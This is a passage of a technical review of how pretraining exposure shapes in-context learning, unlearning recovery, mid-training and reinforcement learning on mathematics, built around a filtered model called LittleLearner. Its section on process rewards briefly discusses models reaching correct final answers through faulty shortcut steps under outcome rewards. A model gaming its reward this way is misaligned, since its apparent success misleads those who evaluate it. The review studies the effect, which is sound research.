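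A second experiment would fine-tune Unfiltered on LittleLearner's elementary data and then apply GRPO with questions from all grades, so that the two models differed only in their pretraining. If Unfiltered still gained much more on out-of-scope questions, the advanced data used in its original fine-tuning could not be the reason. If most of its advantage disappeared, then most of the advantage in the original comparison would have come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

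Researchers could also train each model on out-of-scope problems that it already solves in 5% to 10% of attempts, so that both start with similar success rates, and then compare the gains. They would need to check those rates with a fresh set of answers, since some problems would fall in this range only by chance. Equal gains would mean that starting success rates explain the widening gap. If LittleLearner still gained less, broad exposure would have to help in some other way, perhaps by making a success on one problem more useful for solving others.

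An easier step would be to count the problems from each grade in the training pool at the start of every segment. If Grade 8 problems made up a substantial share of the pool throughout and LittleLearner's Grade 8 score still did not rise, GRPO would have failed despite having correct answers to reinforce. If the pool contained almost no Grade 8 problems, the run with questions from all grades was in practice another run on elementary mathematics.

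## Few-shot examples and explanations in the prompt

LittleLearner's fine-tuning data contained no worked solutions to advanced problems, but a user can put such solutions in the prompt. In-context learning is when a model performs a task by drawing on examples or explanations in its prompt. The weights stay the same, so the model can use the new text only with abilities it gained in training. It might use the examples only to recognise a task it already knows, or it might work out a rule that is new to it.

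### Recognising a task and learning one

On the first account, a model learns many tasks in pretraining and uses the examples as evidence about which of them the user wants. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, write this as Bayesian inference. If π(t) is the probability of task t in pretraining, and each example consists of an input x and an output y, then

p(t | examples) ∝ π(t) · p(x₁, y₁ | t) · p(x₂, y₂ | t) · …

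Suppose task A was 99 times as common in pretraining as task B, but each example in the prompt is four times as probable under B. After three examples, A is still more probable, with odds of 99 to 64. After four, B has a probability of 72%, and after eight, 99.8%. Tong and colleagues prove that when the number of examples N is large enough, the model's error is at most βe^(−αN) + ε. The rate α depends on how hard it is to tell the right task from its closest competitor, and ε is the gap between the real model and an ideal Bayesian one. But if a task had a probability of zero in pretraining, its probability stays at zero however many examples the user adds.

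On the second account, the model learns from the examples themselves. In some theories, the network does something like gradient descent while it reads the prompt, adjusting a temporary internal model but not its stored weights.

Min and colleagues (2022) found evidence for the first account when they gave the examples random labels and performance hardly changed. If a model still classifies film reviews correctly after a prompt that labels "The movie is great" as negative, it cannot have learned the classification from the prompt. It must have used the examples for something else, such as recognizing that the task is to judge sentiment and that the possible answers are "positive" and "negative".

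To separate the two abilities, *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) tested models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters on 16 classification datasets, using three kinds of label.

| Labels in the examples | What the model can use |
|---|---|
| Correct words, such as "positive" | Recognition and learning |
| The same words, assigned at random | Recognition only |
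| Arbitrary numbers, assigned consistently | Learning the new labels |

With random labels, even the smallest models scored above chance after eight examples, by about 10 percentage points for the smallest GPT-3 model. Using larger models or more examples improved little on this. When arbitrary numbers replaced the labels, more examples barely changed small models' scores, but large models improved steeply. Given 16 examples, the largest GPT-3 model and a 66-billion-parameter OPT model did as well with arbitrary numbers as with ordinary labels. Min and colleagues had mostly tested models of up to 13 billion parameters, which helps explain why correct labels had mattered so little in their results.

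Factors other than size also matter. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, tracked both abilities during pretraining and found that the two compete. Models learned less well from prompts when the competition was stronger. When the researchers combined two small models, the pair outperformed a single model with more than twice the parameters.

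Task learning, as Pan and colleagues call it, is also a modest achievement. A model that learns to write 0 for a bad review and 1 for a good one could already tell them apart, and has only learned new names for them. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the model may be matching the patterns in the prompt to concepts from pretraining, in which case task learning would be an advanced form of recognition. On harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, performance with arbitrary labels improved less with larger models and more examples.

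Once a model has recognised its task, further examples may add nothing. Li and colleagues saw this when they used Gemini to sort documents by school grade for LittleLearner's corpus. Adding two labelled documents per grade band to the instructions roughly doubled the cost but didn't change the accuracy.

### How a prompt can go beyond pretraining

The survey *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026) distinguishes more finely between choosing a familiar task, combining known relations and inferring an unfamiliar rule. A robot might choose between two bins it has used before, combine two constraints it knows separately, or work out from an example that larger objects go into higher-numbered slots. The survey cites experiments in which models inferred mathematical functions they had not seen in training, and others in which more varied training tasks led to more general learning.

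A model's pretraining affects both what it knows and how well it can learn from a prompt. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes in-context learning as a learning algorithm that the model acquires during pretraining, and notes that new tasks must be somewhat related to the pretraining tasks. LittleLearner's filter removed algebra, but it may also have removed text that gave practice in learning new rules, such as advanced textbooks, which often define a symbol and then use it for the rest of the chapter.

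Unfamiliar wording is a smaller obstacle than an unfamiliar task. In Indian English, "please revert" can mean "please reply", but a model may have seen "revert" mostly in programming, where it means "undo". Tong and colleagues show that if the user sticks to one unfamiliar expression, it adds a fixed amount of misleading evidence, which enough examples will outweigh. If every example uses a different unfamiliar expression, the misleading evidence grows along with the useful evidence and may cancel it. The proof assumes that the model knows the underlying task and that its probabilities extend in a particular way to prompts that never occurred in pretraining. We can't tell from the pretraining data alone whether a real model's probabilities extend that way.

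Tong and colleagues propose handling a task that had zero probability in pretraining with a plan made of familiar steps. The model has practised each step, so it never has to select the whole task, but errors accumulate. A model that performs each of ten steps correctly 95% of the time completes the plan about 60% of the time if the errors are independent. If its accuracy on just one of those steps is only 20%, it completes the plan about 13% of the time. Their analysis doesn't address how a model might find a plan. An explanation in the prompt can supply one, but it helps much less if the model can't perform one of the steps.

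Models often fail to use new information that they have evidently taken in. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) tested models with prompts that gave words new meanings. Open-weight models struggled to apply these meanings even when their internal representations encoded them, and the best commercial reasoning models were unreliable too. Dai and colleagues had similarly found that fine-tuned models memorised facts but could not combine them.

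*CL-bench* (2026) contains 1,899 tasks, each requiring new knowledge from one of 500 supplied contexts. GPT-5.1, the best model tested, solved 23.7% of them. So learning from a prompt was still hard in early 2026 for models far more capable than LittleLearner, though newer models may do considerably better.

### Solved examples for LittleLearner

Li and colleagues tested few-shot examples on the 5-billion-parameter LittleLearner after supervised fine-tuning. Gemini generated three problems for each school standard, the answers were checked numerically, and the team wrote the solutions by hand.

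In one problem, a boy called Leo finds 27 stones, gets 11 more from his sister and gives 13 to a friend. The natural-prose solution opens with a statement that we need to find the answer, describes each calculation in a sentence (27 + 11 = 38, then 38 − 13 = 25) and ends with a line giving the answer. A compact version contains only equations, and a third gives only the answer. All three versions use the same questions.

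| Examples in the prompt | In-scope pass@1 | Out-of-scope pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 6.0% |
| Natural prose | 36.8% | 5.9% |
| Compact algebra | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| Answers only | 9.2% | 0.2% |

The compact examples halved the in-scope score, and the answer-only examples cut it by almost three quarters. The weights had not changed, so LittleLearner still had whatever arithmetic ability it had before. It probably copied the format of the examples and stopped writing out the intermediate steps its answers depended on. This fits the first account of in-context learning, in which examples show the model what kind of answer to write.

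Li and colleagues also cite the length of the model's answers as evidence that it followed the examples. But they report average lengths of 374, 99 and 41 characters for the three kinds of example, and the same three averages for the model's answers. An exact match in all three cases is implausible, so one set of figures is probably a mistake. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the examples changed the model's behaviour.

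The natural-prose examples raised the in-scope score by 2.8 percentage points, a relative gain of 8%. Each example ends with an answer line in the format the automatic grader detects, so some of the gain may come from answers being easier to parse. The same relative gain out of scope would have been only half a point, which would be easy to miss, so the out-of-scope result rules out a large benefit from these examples but not a small one.

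It is unclear whether the out-of-scope questions came with out-of-scope examples. In the main text, Li and colleagues write that they made three problems for each standard, which suggests that a Grade 8 question followed three solved Grade 8 problems. In the appendix, however, they describe hand-written solutions for only 43 standards, all from Grade 5 or below. If those were the only solutions, the model had to answer Grade 8 questions after reading problems like the one about Leo's stones. Such examples show how to lay out an answer but contain no Grade 8 method, so they probably would not help.

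Even with Grade 8 examples, three may be too few for a model of this size. Pan and colleagues' small models gained little from up to 32 examples when they only had to learn new labels. Those models are several years old, though, and a newer model of the same size may learn better from a prompt. Fine-tuning may also have made LittleLearner less able to learn from examples, since Pan and colleagues cite evidence that instruction tuning strengthens a model's existing associations more than its ability to learn new ones.

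Li and colleagues report no results for Unfiltered with any of these prompts, which is the most serious gap in the experiment. If Unfiltered had improved on out-of-scope questions with the same examples, its broader corpus would be a likely reason. If it had not improved either, LittleLearner's failure could reflect the limits of what a 5-billion-parameter model can do with three examples.

Researchers could also test whether LittleLearner can learn new rules from a prompt at all. They might give it several examples of an invented operation ★ that doubles the first number and adds the second, so that 3 ★ 5 = 11. This rule needs only elementary arithmetic, so a model that couldn't learn it would have a general weakness in using examples, and its failure on Grade 8 problems would be weak evidence about the effect of missing algebra.

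### Explanations for LittleLearner

The explanation prompts come closer to teaching a method. Gemini wrote an explanation for each standard and was told to describe a concrete procedure in three to five sentences, using only operations and vocabulary up to Grade 5. It had to use actual numbers, write a question mark for an unknown, and relate the method to something a pupil would already understand, such as jumps along a number line. It could not use letters for numbers, or words such as "variable", "integer" and "linear".

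Li and colleagues print the explanation for a Grade 6 standard on long division. Its example is 3,432 divided by 12. First, 12 goes into 34 twice, so subtracting 24 leaves 10, and bringing down the 3 makes 103. Then 12 goes into 103 eight times, leaving 7, and bringing down the 2 makes 72, which is six times 12, so the answer is 286. The explanation ends by comparing the method to finding the missing side of a rectangle by removing known pieces of its area.

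These explanations made no difference to LittleLearner's performance and, unlike the few-shot examples, did not noticeably change its responses. The model seems to have largely ignored them, perhaps partly because its fine-tuning data consisted of solved word problems and questions about reading passages, which give little practice in applying a described method to a new problem. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether LittleLearner could carry out an advanced method if it followed the instructions.

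The explanation of long division shows that at least some out-of-scope standards had their own explanations. But long division is already Grade 5 work, and LittleLearner did about as well as Unfiltered on the Grade 6 version without help. Explaining Grade 8 algebra under the same rules would be much harder, because what 5x means can't be explained without using letters.

A small model may also be unable to use explanations that would help a larger one. Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, added explanations to the answers in few-shot examples and found that only large models benefited. The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Lampinen and colleagues explained particular answers, while Li and colleagues described a general method. Parameter count cannot be the only reason, however, because newer models of about LittleLearner's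 size can follow quite elaborate instructions.

### Recovering suppressed algorithms

Zhao and colleagues give an example using Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a 4-billion-parameter model with general pretraining and further training in step-by-step reasoning. They chose 20 well-known algorithms and, for each, used unlearning to stop a copy of the model from describing it. They gave the copy programming problems that required that algorithm or an equivalent one, with time limits that slower methods would exceed. The model could run code, submit a solution and revise it after feedback, for up to 20 rounds.

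Each problem came with no hint, a high-level hint or step-by-step instructions. For Dijkstra's method of finding shortest paths, the high-level hint is to repeatedly choose the unvisited point that appears closest to the start and use it to update the distances to its neighbours. The step-by-step version adds how to set the initial distances, when to replace a distance and when to stop. Zhao and colleagues ran 128 attempts per algorithm at each hint level and counted an algorithm as recovered if at least one attempt succeeded.

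| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | No hint | High-level hint | Step-by-step hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms recovered after unlearning | 50% | 65% | 100% |
| Successful attempts after unlearning | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Algorithms solved by the original model | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| Successful attempts by the original model | 80.7% | 77.8% | 79.3% |

The other two models in the experiment followed the same pattern. With successive levels of hint, Gemma-4-12B recovered 55%, 70% and 100% of the algorithms, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which does not produce long reasoning, recovered 30%, 45% and 80%. Without hints, all three models failed to recover the same nine algorithms. These included all six that a programming site rates as harder, but only one of the 12 it rates as easier.

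Step-by-step instructions give the algorithm away, so recovery with them tests whether the model can follow a procedure. For Strassen's fast method of multiplying matrices, the instructions list all seven products the program must compute and how to combine them. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Thinking never found this method with no hint or a high-level one, but succeeded in 25% of attempts with the full instructions. The original model also failed every time without the full instructions and succeeded in 38% of attempts with them, so unlearning cannot explain the initial failures. The instructions let the model do something it had not managed in 128 attempts, using steps it already knew, such as splitting, adding and multiplying matrices. Tong and colleagues' analysis allows for this kind of success.

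Instructions can also hurt a model's performance when it already has a working method. With step-by-step hints, the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score fell from 44.5% to 1.6% on the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the cheapest way to assign workers to jobs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the model recalls the algorithm as a whole without hints, but implements the description line by line with them and makes more mistakes.

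Feedback on failed programs raised the unlearned Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate but didn't help it recover more algorithms. The model succeeded in 20.5% of attempts without feedback, 30.1% with comments it wrote itself, and 36.6% with comments from a stronger model, and it recovered 50% of the algorithms in every case. The comments helped it complete approaches it could already find, but it needed hints to find others.

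### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

The hints worked on a model whose pretraining had almost certainly covered all 20 algorithms, and unlearning may have left much of that knowledge in the weights. Zhao and colleagues asked each unlearned copy of Qwen3-4B-Thinking about the algorithm it was meant to forget. On average, 96% of the answers revealed no knowledge of the algorithm, but for Dijkstra's algorithm only 72% did. The unlearning data also left out the programming problems, so a copy could have stopped naming or describing an algorithm but kept the skills needed to program it.

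A second experiment shows how easily a model's knowledge can become hard to access. Zhao and colleagues did not change the weights and only prevented the models from writing tokens that begin the names of algorithms. Across four models, the average success rate fell by 23 percentage points. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's success rate fell from 69.5% to zero on Stoer–Wagner, a method for finding the links with the smallest total weight whose removal splits a network in two.

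The blocked tokens also occur in ordinary reasoning, so part of such a drop could come from impairing the model's reasoning in general. But blocking the tokens for Stoer–Wagner lowered the model's score on a mathematics competition only from 81% to 71%. All 128 attempts failed even though the weights that had produced successful programs were unchanged, so the model evidently relied on the name to retrieve the method.

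If the knowledge is still in the weights, a short hint may be enough to bring it back. After unlearning, Qwen3-4B-Instruct never solved the problems for Bellman–Ford, another shortest-path algorithm, but with a high-level hint it succeeded in 84% of attempts. The hint contains far less information than a working program, so most of what the model needed must have come from its training. If the model never had the knowledge, the prompt has to supply whatever the model can't work out from what it does know.

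Unlearning one algorithm also leaves related algorithms in place. In one failed attempt at Dijkstra's algorithm, the model considered its central idea, always processing the nearest point next, but rejected it because it associated the approach with Prim's algorithm, which connects all the points of a network at the lowest total cost. Prim's algorithm has almost the same structure, so the model was close to a solution. LittleLearner has no comparable advantage with Grade 8 algebra, because its filter also removed the surrounding subject.

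Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rate as an approximate upper limit on the ability to invent an algorithm, because leftover knowledge can only help. But unlearning may have damaged the models. Average scores for the copies of Qwen3-4B-Thinking fell from 81% to 77% on competition mathematics and from 55% to 50% on general programming. A model that had never met an algorithm might therefore do better than an unlearned one in some cases. They acknowledge that the two kinds of model are not equivalent and suggest retraining models without the target knowledge.

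### Programming from examples with a 1930 model

The talkie project's main model learned from text published before 1931, so the programming language Python was missing from its pretraining. In *Introducing talkie*, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford (2026) test whether such models can learn Python from a prompt. They placed several randomly chosen Python functions before each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, which comes from the Codex paper. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct.

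The historical models improved slowly with size but solved far fewer problems than models with the same architecture trained on the modern web. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one adding two inputs, or a slight change to a program in the prompt.

The most impressive case involves a cipher that moves each letter five places along the alphabet. The problem includes the complete encoding function and asks for one that decodes the result. The model copied the function and correctly changed the plus sign before the 5 to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but with 100 attempts at each problem, a model that copies code with occasional errors could also produce the minus sign by chance. The page does not give the number of attempts that succeeded. A better test would compare how often the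 model makes this change when the task calls for it and when it does not.

If the model understood what it was doing, it had learned a new notation for a familiar operation, since subtraction and letter ciphers existed long before 1930 and only Python was new. This fits Tong and colleagues' claim that consistent examples can overcome unfamiliar wording when the model already knows the underlying task. The result gives no evidence that the prompt taught the model an operation it lacked.

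The shortage of code in the old texts is probably the main reason for the gap with the web-trained models, but there are others. The old books were scanned automatically, which introduces many errors. In the project's experiments, models trained on such scans reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions with the same computation. Simple cleaning of the scans raised this to 70%. The talkie-lm team also cautions on its code page that the two corpora differ in subject as well as period.

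The 1930 model scored much closer to its modern twin after ricdomolm fine-tuned both on software repair, though on a different and very hard test. The fine-tuning data contained far more programming than a prompt with a few functions. Levine and colleagues did not report how the results change with the number of examples, so a much longer prompt might have taught the model more.

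## How much pretraining exposure reinforcement learning needs

Comparing LittleLearner with Unfiltered can't show how much exposure to advanced mathematics GRPO would have needed. To find out, researchers have to pretrain several models that differ only in their exposure to a subject, then give them all the same reinforcement learning. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) did this with 100-million-parameter models and artificial word problems, so training costs little and researchers know exactly what each model was trained on.

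### Word problems with a known number of steps

A program builds each problem from a network of quantities. Some are given, and the solver calculates the others by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. The number of operations measures the problem's difficulty. The program then turns the network into a story about zoo animals, schools or film festivals, so the same calculation can appear in any of the three settings.

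The stories leave some relations unstated. One problem gives the numbers of elementary schools, high schools and medical schools in a city, and the solver has to know that the city's total number of schools is their sum. A model therefore needs to learn both arithmetic and something about each setting.

Zhang and colleagues trained each model from scratch on 10 billion tokens of these problems with worked solutions, and on nothing else. They counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate quantity had the right value and came from the right inputs. This rule excludes most of the lucky guesses that can inflate pass@k.

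### Gains just beyond the covered problems

In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations in all three settings. Within 128 attempts, the base model solved nearly all of these, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The team then ran GRPO on about 200,000 problems from one of four ranges.

| Operations in the GRPO problems | Position relative to pretraining | Reward during training |
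|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 | Covered | Levels off |
| 9 to 12 | Partly covered | Rises |
| 11 to 14 | Just beyond | Rises |
| 17 to 20 | Far beyond | Levels off |

On covered problems, GRPO raised pass@1 but not pass@128, whichever range it used. This is amplification, but it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't extend a model's abilities, because pass@128 was already close to 100% and could hardly have risen.

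Harder problems left more room for improvement, and training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 by up to 42 percentage points, both at that length and on problems with 15 to 20 operations. The base model scored near zero on the longest problems. Even a 0.1% chance of solving each one per attempt would have given it a pass@128 of about 12%, so its correct solutions were rarer than that. GRPO therefore brought new solutions into the model's effective support. Because the model already knew every operation in these solutions, it learned to combine known operations rather than to perform new ones.

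On problems with 17 to 20 operations, nearly every group of sampled answers must have been entirely wrong, so the model could learn almost nothing through GRPO. On problems with 11 to 14, some groups contained a correct answer, and what the model learned from them carried over to longer problems, as it did with Prakash and Buvanesh's graphs. Zhang and colleagues recommend training on problems that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and updating the selection as the model improves.

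They also varied the share of longer problems, with roughly 7 to 10 operations, in the pretraining corpus. When this share was 20%, GRPO raised pass@128 on the hardest problems by more than 22 points, its largest relative gain. With a larger share, GRPO added less but the final score was higher. A small gain from reinforcement learning can therefore mean that the model had already learned most of the skill in pretraining.

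### A new story setting

To test exposure, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations. School problems, all of the simplest kind (two operations), made up 0%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the corpus. The researchers then trained the models with GRPO on equal parts zoo and school problems, with up to 20 operations in both.

When school problems made up none or only 0.1% of the pretraining data, GRPO failed to teach the model to apply its arithmetic to them. With 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. The corpus contained no long school problems, so the model must have combined the long calculations it learned from the zoo stories with the vocabulary and unstated relations it learned from the short school examples.

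The appendix reports two variations that change how one should read the 1% figure.

| School problems in pretraining | Share of school problems in GRPO | Transfer to the school setting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | None |
| 0.1%, two operations | 50% | None |
| 1%, two operations | 50% | Strong |
| 1%, two operations | 0% or 1% | Very little |
| 1%, two operations | 10% | Strong |
| 0.1%, 2 to 20 operations | 0% | Substantial |

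The amount of pretraining exposure a model needs depends on what the examples contain and on the later training. When the school problems in pretraining covered every level of difficulty, 0.1% of the corpus was enough, and the model needed no school problems in GRPO. When pretraining included only the simplest school problems, 1% was not enough unless about a tenth of the GRPO problems also came from the school setting. With that tenth, pass@128 rose by more than 76 points.

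Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the model creates new reasoning structures on harder problems, because its correct solutions to those problems look less like the zoo solutions. But they count a solution as correct only if it follows the structure of the problem. Longer problems can have many more structures, so correct solutions would look less familiar even if the model always applied the same general method.

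### Rewards for correct steps

To discourage faulty solutions that happen to end in the right number, Zhang and colleagues tried the reward

R = α · R_outcome + (1 − α) · R_process,

where R_process is the share of intermediate quantities that the model calculated correctly. In a stricter version, the model earned the outcome reward only if every step was right. After training on 11 to 14 operations, the scores on problems with 15 to 20 were:

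| Reward | Pass@1 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 5.6% | 23.2% |
| 20% outcome, 80% process | 9.9% | 27.7% |
| 50% outcome, 50% process | 9.0% | 26.2% |
| Outcome only if every step is correct | 9.7% | 25.8% |

These gains are less surprising than they look, because the test also requires every step to be correct, and the process rewards, unlike the outcome reward, trained the model directly on that criterion.

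A *Reproduction logbook* from a 2026 challenge on checking conference papers disputes the claim that process rewards improve reasoning. It cites a results table released with the paper, in which process rewards reduced the rate of shortcuts on the hardest problems from 46% to 38% or 25%, but also reduced pass@128 from 42.8% to 3.1% or 0.7%. The table and the paper can't describe the same runs, since pass@128 with the outcome reward alone is 42.8% in the table and 23.2% in the paper. Until someone explains the difference, the evidence that process rewards reduce shortcuts is stronger than the evidence that they help the model solve more problems.

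The *Reproduction logbook* marks the paper's other main claims as verified, including those about the 1% exposure and the 11-to-14 range. However, the audit checked only the published figures, data and model files. It did not train any models, so an independent team would have to repeat the training to find out whether the thresholds hold.

### Mid-training with the same computation

If a model lacks the exposure it needs, developers can add the missing material in mid-training. Zhang and colleagues tested how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and GRPO. Both stages used mostly problems with 11 to 14 operations.

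To compare the compute each method uses, they converted GRPO into an equivalent number of mid-training tokens. Mid-training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token. GRPO takes about ten: two to generate the token, two to compute its probability under the reference model and six for the update. GRPO therefore uses about 5/3 as much compute per token. With six answers per question and 2,048 tokens per answer, including the question, one GRPO question takes as much compute as mid-training on 20,480 tokens.

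On problems with 15 to 20 operations, mid-training followed by GRPO beat GRPO alone by 10.8 points. Using 80% of the computation for mid-training gave the highest pass@1 on problems with 11 to 14 operations, but using 80% for GRPO worked better on the longer problems. The model saw worked solutions of moderate length during mid-training, and GRPO then extended the method to lengths that neither stage had covered.

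The advantage of mid-training shrank as the budget grew. For pass@128 on the hardest problems, the mixture with 80% GRPO was best at a budget of 4.2 billion tokens, but GRPO alone was best from 8.4 billion up. With enough computation, the model apparently learned from GRPO much of what the demonstrations would have taught it. This was possible because it could already solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations.

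The 10.8-point lead is less exact than it looks because the compute accounting has two weaknesses. The formula uses 2,048 tokens, which is the maximum length of a question and its answer together. If most were shorter, the formula overstates GRPO's compute and gives it too few steps. The main text also compares 1 billion tokens of mid-training with 100 steps of GRPO, which by the formula take as much compute as 2.1 billion tokens. The budgets in the appendix do match, and the mismatch in the main text, if real, would have favoured training with GRPO alone.

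### Why Llama and Qwen respond differently

Mid-training may also explain why, among web-scale models, reinforcement learning greatly improves the mathematics of Alibaba's Qwen models but does much less for Meta's Llama models. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *OctoThinker*, confirmed this previously reported difference by training Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B with the same GRPO recipe. Qwen improved on every test and gradually wrote longer solutions. Llama typically began with a final answer, then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. It gained little, and it got worse on GSM8K.

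Neither company has published its corpus, so the team could not look for the cause directly. Instead, they gave Llama 20 billion tokens of mid-training on different data and repeated the reinforcement learning each time. The quality of the mathematical text strongly affected the results. GRPO produced large gains after mid-training on MegaMath-Web-Pro, a collection of refined web pages, but only small gains after FineMath-4plus, another collection, with which the model still repeated itself. Adding long worked solutions that included checking and backtracking improved the results further but made GRPO unstable.

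An ordinary test of the base model may not show everything it gained from mid-training. Before reinforcement learning, Llama scored about the same with 70 billion tokens of mid-training as with 100 billion, but after reinforcement learning the 100-billion-token version did better.

Wang and colleagues trained their final models on 200 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text, then on 20 billion tokens with more worked solutions and instructions. The first stage alone raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama from 30% to 56% on GSM8K and from 7% to 22% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. After GRPO, the version trained on long solutions performed about as well as Qwen2.5 of the same size.

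The experiment shows that more mathematical training can remove Llama's disadvantage, but not that Qwen gained its advantage the same way. Qwen may also have seen some of the test problems. Other researchers found that a Qwen2.5 mathematics model could complete many MATH500 problems word for word, while a Llama model almost never could. The added training used 220 billion tokens, two and a half times LittleLearner's entire corpus. Llama already knew a fair amount of mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about a subject missing from pretraining altogether.

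Smaller amounts can also have a large effect. *PRISM* (2026) reports that mid-training on about 27 billion tokens, followed by reinforcement learning, raised the average score on six reasoning benchmarks from under 12 to between 29 and 42. It found reinforcement learning much less effective when applied directly to the base models. The choice of data mattered much more in mid-training than in reinforcement learning, which fits the finding that advanced GRPO questions made no observed difference to LittleLearner.

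IBM Research's *How an extra training step can unlock AI’s reasoning power* breaks down the gain for Granite-3.3-8B, one of the models in that study. Its score on MATH500 was 16.9% before mid-training, 75.5% after it and 79.5% after reinforcement learning. Its average answer also grew from 120 to 2,254 tokens during mid-training. Some of the 58.6-point gain from mid-training probably came from writing out calculations the model could already do, rather than from new mathematical knowledge.

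### Which habits reinforcement learning amplifies

When a corpus contains several ways of solving the same problem, its composition also influences which one the model still uses after reinforcement learning. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters on mathematical text and up to three large sets of solved problems. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 contain solutions written as computer code in different styles, while OpenMathInstruct2 has solutions in ordinary English. The format of an answer therefore showed which set the model was imitating.

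They then trained the models on GSM8K questions with an outcome reward, mostly using PPO. Within one pass through the questions, a 150-million-parameter model that had seen all three formats came to write almost all its answers in the style of TinyGSM. Its pass@1 also rose most during that pass. By the end of training, its pass@64 had fallen slightly, probably because it no longer used the other methods.

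Reinforcement learning usually settles on the most accurate answer format, but not always, and that format need not be the most common one at the start. One model at first wrote 62% of its answers in the style of OpenMathInstruct1 and 28% in the style of TinyGSM, but switched to TinyGSM during training. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the new model began with a similar split but settled on OpenMathInstruct1, even though its TinyGSM answers were more accurate at the start, and it ended with a lower score than the first model. Two base models can therefore behave similarly and still respond differently to the same training because their pretraining data differed.

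Model size also affected the outcome. When the corpus contained all three sets, the 1-billion-parameter model converged on English solutions, even though this was initially its rarest format and the TinyGSM format was more accurate. In the smaller model, a stronger KL penalty preserved some of the other formats and kept pass@64 stable with little loss in pass@1. GRPO converged in the same way as PPO but was less stable.

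The pretraining corpus also affected how much reinforcement learning helped on harder problems. After reinforcement learning on the same GSM8K questions, three 1-billion-parameter models with OpenMathInstruct2 in their corpora rose from 33–35% to about 44% on MATH500. The model with TinyGSM alone rose from 4.8% to 9.6%, and the one with OpenMathInstruct1 but not OpenMathInstruct2 rose from 8.6% to 12.6%. Zhao and colleagues credit both OpenMathInstruct sets, which include problems similar to those in the test. But the model with only the first set gained slightly less than the one with neither, so the results support a benefit only from OpenMathInstruct2.

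### More pretraining, faster gains

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of pretraining rather than the mixture. They used chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict moves in human games, then fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play. Finally, they trained the models on puzzles with GRPO, rewarding a solution only if every move was correct.

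Models with a lower pretraining loss scored higher after reinforcement learning. For a given amount of GRPO computation, the rank correlation between loss and score was 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude. Each tenfold increase in GRPO computation added a roughly constant number of points to pass@1, and the gain was larger for models that had seen more games during pretraining. Model size had a weaker effect.

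This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning adds less when pretraining is more thorough. The difference probably comes from how much room the tests left for improvement. Shen and colleagues measured the rates on puzzles of intermediate difficulty, which none of their models had mastered, and they note that the rates fall when a strong model approaches the maximum score on easier puzzles. More pretraining therefore speeds up later learning as long as the test has enough unsolved problems.

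For pass@1, the best share of computation to give reinforcement learning also increases with total computation. For a 20-million-parameter model, GRPO's best share rose from 5% to 32%. But pass@16 hardly changed during GRPO for the larger models, and additional pretraining often improved it more than GRPO did.

To find out why, the team examined how GRPO changed the probability of individual moves. On easy puzzles, it mostly reinforced correct moves that already had a high probability in the fine-tuned model. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also often reinforced a wrong move that was already the most likely one. Shen and colleagues' description of the low-probability moves as nearly absent beforehand is too strong for many of them, because a move with a probability of 4% has about an even chance of appearing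 at least once in 16 attempts.

The same relationships appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text, with reinforcement learning applied at different points between 10 billion and 200 billion tokens. In both the chess and math experiments, every model had seen plenty of the subject. Any collection of chess games, for example, teaches how the pieces move. The results therefore show the benefit of more exposure once a model has some, but they don't establish how little would be enough to start.

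### Does the 1% threshold hold elsewhere?

Only the exposure test with school stories bears directly on the minimum exposure needed, and it compared just four levels. The threshold lay between 0.1% and 1% for those models and that training. There are several reasons to expect a different threshold for a larger model or a natural subject.

A percentage may be the wrong unit. If the shares refer to tokens, 1% of the toy corpus is 100 million tokens of very simple school problems. The same amount would be about 0.1% of LittleLearner's corpus and less than 0.001% of the largest K2-Horizon model's. If the model needs a certain number of examples, large corpora will easily contain enough for many subjects. But if it needs a certain share, because other material would otherwise crowd the subject out, most specialised subjects on the web would fall short. Zhang and colleagues kept the corpus at 10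 billion tokens throughout, so their results can't show whether the number or the share matters.

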